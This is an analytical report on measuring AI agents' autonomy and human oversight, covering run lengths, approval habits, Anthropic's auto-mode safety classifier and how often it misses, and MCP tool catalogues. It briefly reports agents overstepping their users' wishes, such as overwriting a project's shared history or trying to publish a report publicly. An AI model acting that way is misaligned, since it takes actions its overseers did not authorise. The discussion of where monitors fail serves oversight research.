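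In the developer interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), the runs that stood out as long lasted 15 to 20 minutes for one heavy user and 20 to 25 minutes for another participant's prototypes.

OpenAI also measured how many hours of agent work each person starts in a day. The median for its staff was 2.5 hours as of 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was 71 hours, up 88 percent since April, according to Vaughan (2026), a summary of the paper that is also called *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Since a day has only 24 hours, people at that level must have been running many agents at once, and 28.6 percent of staff regularly oversaw five or more. Someone who spent ten hours watching one agent at a time would see about a seventh of those 71 hours as they happened. If each turn was short, turn-length statistics would show nothing unusual.

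OpenAI's staff are far from typical users because they have no usage limits and know the models well. Johnston and colleagues present them as an example of how people may use agents once the obstacles to adoption are gone. Outside the company, a little over 10 percent of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point in a given week.

### Records set in demonstrations

Companies also publicise runs that last for days, which belong in a separate category from ordinary use. Asana, which makes project-management software, had up to four Codex agents rewrite a large set of tests over two weeks. According to Moore (2026) in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, the prompt was five sentences long, the job cost about $12,000, and Asana had expected it to take at least five years. An engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change before it was merged, so the longest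 unattended stretch in those two weeks was probably a night.

Such runs also depend on preparation that most users skip. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a demonstration that began with writing a file to set the goals, limits and tests for completion. The agent then drew up milestones, each small enough to finish and check before it moved on. A demonstration like this shows that a long run is possible under good conditions, but not how often people attempt one or how many attempts failed before the one OpenAI described.

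Some newer features will make long runs harder to time. In August 2026 Cursor, a maker of coding software, let its cloud agents start work in response to activity on a code change or in a chat thread, and keep working toward a goal until they meet it. Moore also describes a Claude Code update in which an agent with an unfinished goal checks in by itself after thirty minutes. A turn begins with a user's instruction, but these agents can start work without a new one. Logs that count only turns could therefore record a week of intermittent activity as dozens of short runs, or omit it.

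### Whether people give models less autonomy than they could handle

Anthropic argues that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that existing models could have handled more autonomy than people gave them. Its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of run length climbed smoothly across several model releases. If the models' abilities had limited run length, the longest runs should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic takes the smooth climb as a sign that other factors were at work, such as growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements. Data from its own staff's sessions seem to support this. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

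The smooth curve is weak evidence that ability doesn't set the pace. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and people don't all move to a new model on the same day, so a jump in ability could easily look like a gradual rise. Jellyfish Research separated its records by model and found a difference. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it went above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. This doesn't prove that ability sets the pace, because the people who try a new model in its first weeks are probably also the ones who push it hardest.

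Better models could explain the figures for Anthropic's staff, since they would by themselves raise success and reduce the need to step in. If so, autonomy was keeping up with ability, and there may have been no overhang. To show an overhang, Anthropic would have to use a single model, randomly assign similar tasks to close or loose supervision, and find that loose supervision did no harm.

Subtracting turn length from METR's time horizon does not measure the overhang, because the time horizon is based on how long a person would need for a task, while turn length is how long the agent ran. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time, and the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes. The difference of more than four hours is not necessarily unused autonomy. An agent might finish a five-hour job in 20 minutes,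 in which case the user has handed over a task at the limit of the model's time horizon but the log shows only a 20-minute turn. A long turn may also come from an easy task, as when an agent waits three hours for a build.

Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest people's trust lags behind what models can do. Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison between their 55-minute figure and a 12-hour time horizon. Even if the numbers were in the same units, part of the gap would reflect sensible caution. A developer who needs a model to succeed 95% of the time should give it tasks shorter than the five-hour ones it completes only half the time.

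If models can already work unattended for longer than people let them, a change in habits or default settings could lengthen unattended runs within weeks, without any new model for safety testers to examine first.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without asking, and also interrupted it more often while it worked. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, compared with around 9 percent for more experienced users.

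Anthropic thinks people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would explain why the two rates rise together, and it's a reasonable way to supervise work that people can test and undo. But some of the effect is mechanical, because a user who is asked to approve every command can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt.

The comparison also mixes how experienced users are with how heavily they use the agent. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, about five months before it published. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have liked auto-approve from their first week. Following the same users over time would show whether individuals change as they gain experience.

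Interruptions are weaker evidence about safety than they might appear, because stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists for them. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 11 percent it requested confirmation before acting, and in 12 percent it requested missing credentials or access. The requests for credentials or access are worth tracking separately because an agent's permissions may grow after each one.

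SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) found a different balance from Anthropic's study, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns and users interrupting 4.5 percent. The two studies may not be counting the same thing, since Anthropic's reasons for stopping include gathering test results, while SWE-chat's count appears to be based on uses of a specific question tool. Both of SWE-chat's rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

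In SWE-chat, most supervision came after the agent had finished. Users followed about 46 percent of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. This figure is approximate because a language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test cases. Correcting work afterwards is fine for unreleased code but can't undo an email that has already been sent.

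People do seem to pay attention earlier, when the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. That step makes up only 0.1 percent of all tool calls, but 14.7 percent of the interrupted turns broke off there. Anthropic similarly reports that its users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

A survey suggests that developers who review agents' code carefully often approve agents' actions with less care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing code will not catch a command that deletes data or exposes a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of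 security incidents were *more* likely to approve actions without a close look, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about the most incidents. Developers who reported giving their agents more autonomy were also more likely to do so.

The sample came from LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues started with 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds, most of them because the respondent finished too fast. They had planned to ask about autonomy using the five user roles from operator to observer, but pilot participants found these hard to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale.

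### A million tool calls from customers' agents

To study agents that other companies build, Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. By these labels, 73 percent of the calls had a person involved in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 0.8 percent were irreversible.

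The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' comments handles plenty of human writing without any human directing it. So at least 27 percent of the calls probably had nobody involved. The labels can also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

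People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

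The 0.8 percent amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample alone. It is a share of calls, so an agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer. Software engineering, which involves long chains of small edits, accounted for nearly half of the sample. A share of agents, or of money moved, could be quite different.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

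| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

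Most groups scored low on risk, and few scored high on both risk and autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups, including much of the apparent data theft, were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the trades really took place. The scores are useful for little beyond comparing one group with another. For instance, the low score for cryptocurrency trading can't reflect the size of the accounts, because Claude had no reliable way to know it.

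To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of actions that too few customers perform. This is the worst gap for tracking decisive opportunities, because if only one company gave an agent control of something critical, that use would not appear in the results.

### A classifier in place of most prompts

Auto mode has been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, and it changed what these measures mean. Users and administrators who had chosen a different setting kept it, and Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in for a time. Anthropic staff had told Willison that summer that almost everybody at the company was already using it.

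The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without the classifier's approval, but most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, require that approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to make a bad decision.

In Anthropic's account, manual review had mostly stopped working by then. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, though a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. It gave them coding work in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

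They blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both to agree would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

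This is good evidence that a bored person clicking through prompts is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete their company's customer records. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of false alarms in which an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

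That earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action.

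Anthropic later had Apollo Research attack the classifier with synthetic cases, and after changes, the classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. In another test commissioned by Anthropic, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without such a safeguard, so the test could show very little about what auto mode adds.

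The comparison from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But flagging may work differently in the two modes. If each mode had serious harm in ten of 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.5 percent even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

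The classifier has another drawback that average catch rates don't capture. It tends to miss the same kind of command for every user at once, while tired developers let different commands through on different days. It is also a Claude model judging Claude agents, so the two may share blind spots. The average matters most for everyday risks such as a deleted database. But replacing scattered human errors with shared machine errors could make the worst case, in which many copies of one model fail together, more severe even as the average improves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

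### What auto-approve measures now

In mid-2026, before the default changed, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Suppose that after the change, 5 percent start in that mode, 85 percent in auto mode and 10 percent with manual approval. The share of sessions without routine human approval would have risen from 25 to 90 percent, which would look like a large loss of oversight. But the share in which nothing checks the agent would have fallen from 25 to 5 percent. An "auto-approve rate" could refer to either share.

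The old measure also counted many sessions as manually approved when they were largely automatic. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 5 percent of users, such a rule covered every command, and for another 43 percent it covered programs like Python that can run nearly anything. Anthropic says the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so for users who had them, the change added a check on commands that had previously run without one.

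A usable replacement would sort actions by whether a person, a classifier, a standing rule or nothing approved them. It would also record how often people overrule the classifier and how many switch back to manual approval. Blocks are common enough to study. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block.

Because the launch was staggered, Anthropic can use its logs to separate the effect of the new default from that of growing trust. Pro, Max and Team users got auto mode as the default in August, while Enterprise users kept the old default for a while longer. If long runs became more common mainly among the users whose default had changed, much of the new autonomy came from a setting that Anthropic chose. If they increased at the same rate in both groups, the default had little to do with it.

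## What work and which decisions people hand to agents

An agent that runs unattended for twenty minutes may be formatting slides or reconfiguring a live payment system, so to track how agents' authority grows, researchers need to know what task the user handed over and who made the decisions along the way, as well as how long the agent ran. OpenAI and Anthropic look for the task and the decision-maker in the text of their users' sessions. To protect privacy, they have language models read the sessions and show researchers only the totals, so the numbers depend on how the models classify the sessions.

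### Who hands work to Codex

In OpenAI's June 2026 study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Weekly active users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. By then Codex had over 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Developers were still the largest group, but about a fifth of users were other knowledge workers, whose numbers were growing more than three times as fast.

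| | Personal plans | Business and enterprise plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all text written by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

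A fivefold rise in users mostly shows that more people delegate to agents, and each of them may delegate no more than the early users did. We need per-person measures to see whether individuals are delegating more. The Codex study has several, though their quality varies.

In a given week, a little over 10 percent of users run three or more agents at once. The agents' turns only have to overlap for a little more than 30 seconds, so this share would include someone who starts three quick jobs in a row and watches them all finish.

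Skills are sets of instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for its monthly report. The share of active users who used at least one rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March to 26.6 percent on 11 June. A person who writes a skill delegates a kind of task, not just one instance of it. Some skills come in plugins that also connect the agent to outside tools. But the count includes skills that OpenAI preinstalls, like image generation, and these may account for part of the rise.

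Delegation can also spread quickly inside an organisation. In January 2026, OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April Codex wrote about 20 percent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 percent. OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex for more of their work at the time, so the increase was hardly a spontaneous growth of trust. An annual survey would still give little warning of a change this fast.

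### How OpenAI estimated the length of tasks

The best evidence that individuals hand over bigger jobs comes from estimates of how long each job would take a person. OpenAI had a small model, GPT-5 mini, read Codex conversations and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do what the user asked without AI. The model had to ignore waiting time, approvals and the agent's running time. The sample was 0.1 percent of the personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it leaves out business customers.

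The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose about twelvefold, from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. The paper's summary describes the rise since the start of the year as nearly tenfold. The share who made at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

Users probably started asking for bigger jobs, because heavier use alone can't easily explain the rise in both shares. People who make more requests have more chances to make a long one, so heavier use would raise both shares even if the typical request stayed the same. But if all users were alike and only the number of requests changed, the one-hour figures would imply about 2.8 times as many requests per person, which would lift the eight-hour share only to about 6 percent. To reach 25.6 percent, people would have to make about 14 times as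 many requests.

The size of the difference is less certain. Johnston and colleagues tested the model's estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This is good enough to separate easy problems from hard ones. But contestants solve these problems in minutes or at most a few hours, so the test only weakly supports any estimate above eight hours.

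The estimates also describe what people asked for, which may differ from what they got. Somebody who asked for a complete accounting system in one sentence could count toward the 25.6 percent even if Codex returned a rough prototype that nobody used. Requests shrink as a conversation goes on. The first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over a broad job and then correct the details.

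Long tasks don't necessarily need much access. Writing a video game in an empty folder might take a person two weeks, but an agent could do it without access to anything else. Deleting a customer database takes a person one minute. A rise in task length is therefore good evidence that agents are getting more autonomy, but poor evidence that they are getting more dangerous permissions.

### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

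Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions in each session.

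Suppose a user asks for a web page where customers can download their invoices and says it has to work on phones. Claude edits four files and runs the tests. The user made the planning decisions (to build the page and have it work on phones), and Claude made the execution decisions (which files to edit and which commands to run). But if Claude also decides that the invoices will be PDFs, a reader could call that planning, because customers will notice it, or execution, because it is a detail of the code. The percentages depend on many small judgments like this one.

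On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

Even when people decide what to do, an agent can do a lot of harm in deciding how to do it. The agent at Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public site was pursuing a goal its user had set, and its mistake was in how it carried out that goal. The count also weights every decision equally, so choosing a programming language counts as much as running a command that deletes the backups. A version of the count for tracking permissions would report separately who made the decisions that people can't undo.

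In the same study, a typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight actions per prompt when users kept over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. About 2 percent of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500, which would be roughly 170 sessions in a sample of this size.

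Agents did more work per prompt for people who knew more about the task, averaging about five actions in sessions with apparent novices and about 12 in sessions with apparent experts. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work, the model and the month. With those held constant, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9 percent more actions, or about 40 percent in total. If the people who delegate most are also best able to spot a mistake, that is mildly good news. However, part of the link comes from how expertise was measured, because the model that rated it gave higher ratings to people who wrote precise instructions, which can also help an agent get further.

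Anthropic's report gives the 70 and 20 percent as averages for the whole seven months. They are a useful baseline but can't tell us whether Claude's share was growing. Even a series of monthly averages would be hard to interpret, because the work changed so much in that time:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% of sessions | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
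| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

If users make more of the decisions when they write documents than when they fix code, a shift from fixing code to writing documents would raise their average share of decisions even if no one supervised more closely. To find a trend, Anthropic could hold the mix of work constant and use the same model to label old and new sessions.

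The second row matters most for permissions. Operating software includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, which often requires access to systems that other people are using. In seven months, the number of these sessions grew by half relative to the rest. However, the count doesn't distinguish between a hobbyist's website and a bank's servers.

The study also covers only interactive sessions. It excludes those in which Claude Code runs inside another program or an automated pipeline, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Such sessions may have no person present to make decisions, so the user's share of decisions across all of Claude Code is probably lower than the published averages. Even in interactive work, a person's attention is limited. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours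 at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August 2026.

### The automation share from 2025 to 2026

The longest record of delegation is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each report, a Claude model sorts a sample of conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user mostly passes back errors or corrections. These two types make up the automation share. Anthropic calls the other three augmentation. In these, the user asks Claude to explain something, works with Claude on a task over several rounds, or asks Claude to check work the user has done.

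*Economic primitives*, the January 2026 report, added a 1-to-5 score for autonomy, meaning how far the user leaves decisions to Claude. A highly automated task can still involve little autonomy. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which leaves Claude little to decide.

| Sample from the Claude.ai chat service | Automation | Directive | Average autonomy | Change of method |
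|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 27% | | |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | | Claude Sonnet 4 does the sorting |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 3.38 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the sorting |
| February 2026 | 44% | | 3.41 | Newer list of occupations |

The figures for February 2026 come from an unofficial summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). For the starting point, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), the first paper in the series, gives an automation share of 43 percent, while *Economic primitives* gives 41 percent for the same period. The 41 percent is a share of all conversations, including those that fit none of the five types. Without those, it would be about 42 percent.

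Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy. Their August sample was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation, with the automation share at 49 percent, up eight points since January. But the model that sorted the conversations had also changed. When they ran the August sample through the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45 percent, so about half of the rise came from replacing the sorting model.

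Three months later the automation share had fallen four points, and Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had made people work with Claude more collaboratively. That may be right, but Anthropic had also changed the sorting model again, and the drop was exactly as large as the gap between the two models in August. Anthropic says that such changes tend to have modest effects, but an effect of four points would account for the whole drop. From the first sample to February 2026, the automation share rose by only three points, so delegation in chat may have increased slightly or not at all.

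Delegation could grow overall even if its share of chat conversations stayed flat, because the most heavily delegated work was moving out of chat. Coding tasks fell from 40 percent of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34 percent that November. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes coding as continuing to move from Claude.ai to more automated use through the API, much of it in Claude Code. Meanwhile, new users brought casual questions about sports results and the weather to Claude.ai.

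Automation made up 77 percent of API use in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November, then fell sharply in February 2026. The fall may reflect how API use is measured rather than companies taking work back from AI. Anthropic sees API use only as separate requests, and by February Claude Code accounted for a large share of them. A model classifying a single request from the middle of an agent's job, with a long history of earlier steps, might easily label it as a person and Claude working back and forth. If so, the spread of agents would itself have lowered the measured automation share.

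### More autonomy in one product than another

The autonomy score changed by only two or three hundredths of a point between November and February. With a million conversations in each sample, that change is statistically significant, but it is too small to matter in practice.

The gap between products is far larger. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Cadences* report compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, and found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of the gap came from people using Claude Code to make different things, and the rest came from people delegating more when they made the same thing. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

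Better models explain little of the gap in autonomy between Claude Code and chat. Among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People who choose Claude Code may simply like to delegate, so the comparison can't prove that the product changes their behaviour. But it suggests that average autonomy could grow as people move from chat to Claude Code. If a tenth of all chat conversations moved and took on Claude Code's usual level of autonomy, the overall average would rise by nearly 0.04 points, more than the chat average changed in three months.

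Experience also has a different effect in chat than in Claude Code, so how users change in one product is a poor guide to how they change in another. In the February sample, 29 percent of conversations by people who had joined at least six months earlier were directive, compared with 38 percent for newer users. Anthropic had guessed that experienced users would automate more, and it now takes this result as evidence against that. Yet experienced users of Claude Code turn on full auto-approve more often. Perhaps people learn that a chat goes better with several rounds of comments, and that a coding agent that can test its own work needs fewer of them.

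In *Cadences*, Anthropic also switched from week-long samples to continuous sampling and began to group chat with Cowork, so a later automation share would not be comparable with the ones in the table. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated the Index's data page on 26 June, before auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

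Agents need computing power to do the work people delegate to them. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could do. This estimated capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months. Much of the growth came from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

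Computing capacity measures how much agent work is possible. It doesn't show how much of that capacity runs agents or what they have permission to do. Codex's users grew more than fivefold in five months, while capacity growing at Epoch's rate would not quite have doubled. Codex must therefore have been using a larger share of capacity, unless the new users hardly used it.

Capacity matters for control because it limits how many copies of one model can run at once, which is one of the quantities that could bring a decisive opportunity closer. It also shows how fast supervision would have to grow. If agents did 4.6 times as much work and the same people spent the same hours reviewing it, each action would get about a fifth of the attention it got before.

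### Authority that a regulator writes down

Usage data shows what authority people have given agents only after they have given it. When a regulator permits an AI system to make a decision, the terms exist in advance, and anyone with access to them can see when they change.

Utah has a good example. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens in stages:

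| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The actions available to the AI stay the same throughout the pilot, and only its autonomy grows. This makes the pilot much easier to track than a coding agent whose user may change its tools and approval settings on the same day.

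Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The acne pilot covers far fewer drugs but hands over a more important decision, because Nolla's system chooses the treatment, whereas a renewal continues one that somebody has already chosen. The US Food and Drug Administration gave a still narrower permission in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the picture first.

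A hundred patients is a small sample on which to base a change in supervision. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no such mistakes in the first 100. Over 500 patients that chance falls below 1 percent, but the physician would find most of the mistakes after the patients had their prescriptions. This seems a reasonable risk with acne creams, but it would be a bad way to introduce an AI that prescribes opioids.

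The arithmetic also assumes that the physician notices every mistake. They may not, since paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let through most of the dangerous commands, although a physician has more reason to be careful because they could lose their licence. Utah could measure how many mistakes physicians catch by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue. The size of the weekly sample also needs tracking. If it stays the same while the number of patients grows tenfold, the physician will check a tenth of the original share, even if the written rules don't change.

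## Counts of published agents and of the tools built for them

Few agents have a regulator that records what they may do, and the logs of their actions belong to the companies that host them. Outsiders can more easily see the tools that developers build for agents, because many developers publish their MCP servers and describe what each tool does. A catalogue of these tools can show which systems people are preparing to connect agents to, but not how many agents are connected or what they do with that access.

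### How Stein arrived at 177,436 tools

For a UK AI Security Institute study published in March 2026, Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark). Stein added servers from Smithery, an online registry, and from two popular lists. This gave 73,338 candidates, many of them duplicates, documentation or unrelated code. Stein removed the duplicates and the projects without stars, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was an MCP server, and kept only servers whose public description clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, an average of about nine each.

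The same model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, based on the tool's name, description and inputs. A tool that fetches database records counts as perception, and one that runs Python code counts as action. The model also labelled each server as narrow or general, and each tool got its server's label.

To check the labels, Stein had 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning label samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81 percent of the perception, reasoning and action labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 out of 1. Agreement was only 72 percent, with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server was narrow or general.

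The model called about 21 percent of servers general, so a person who answered "narrow" every time would have agreed with it on about 79 percent of a typical sample, which is more than the actual 72 percent. The trend in downloads may still be sound, because a few very popular servers dominate it and some of those are easy to label, such as Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser, which is plainly general. But one wrong label on a server that popular could change the whole trend.

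### The shift towards tools that act

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the main public collections of ready-made code for JavaScript and Python. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Their monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the number of published tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
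|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Tools for particular programs and services drove the early rise in action tools. Most of the later growth came from tools that let agents use the open web through a browser or control a whole computer. About 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose tools were of tools that can act, whereas 95 percent of downloads of perception tools were of tools limited to a narrow environment, such as one company's data.

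Registered companies' servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study, so they largely determine the overall trend. The company figures therefore provide little independent confirmation of that trend.

The rise from 27 to 65 percent also seems to have happened early. Action tools made up 64.8 percent of downloads over the whole 16 months, almost the same as in the final month. Since most of the downloads came late in the period, the share had probably been near 65 percent for some time. The starting figure comes from the first days of MCP, when a few servers could have a large effect on the share. Extrapolating the rise to 90 percent by 2027 would be a mistake.

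Stein read each older server's tool list once, in October 2025, and applied it to every month since the server appeared. A server that could only read files in December 2024 and gained a delete tool the next summer would count as having had that tool all along. If this was common, the early action share was lower than reported and the rise steeper. The total number of published tools can hardly fall, because servers stay in the count after their developers abandon them.

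### Tools that AI helped to write

A server counts as AI-assisted if its project shows a trace of a coding agent in the first 30 days, such as a settings file for the agent or a saved change that names it as co-author. Claude Code accounted for 69 percent of these servers.

The share of new servers with traces of coding agents rose from 6 to 62 percent partly because AI help became easier to detect. A developer who copied code out of a chatbot in January 2025 left no sign of it, while many coding agents sign their work automatically. Stein ran a detector of AI-written text on the descriptions of 197 projects, and it flagged 85. Only 24 of those 85 had shown traces of coding agents in the earlier search, so AI had probably helped with more than 6 percent of new servers at the start.

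"AI-assisted" also covers everything from servers whose author accepted a few suggestions to servers written entirely by an agent. Somebody still has to connect the server and supply any password it needs, so the label doesn't mean that agents were widening their own access.

Now that tools are easier to write, the number published is a poorer measure of demand, because developers can build and publish a server in an afternoon even if nobody wants it. The count could also understate what agents can do, because an agent may write a tool when it needs one and never publish it. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if that becomes normal.

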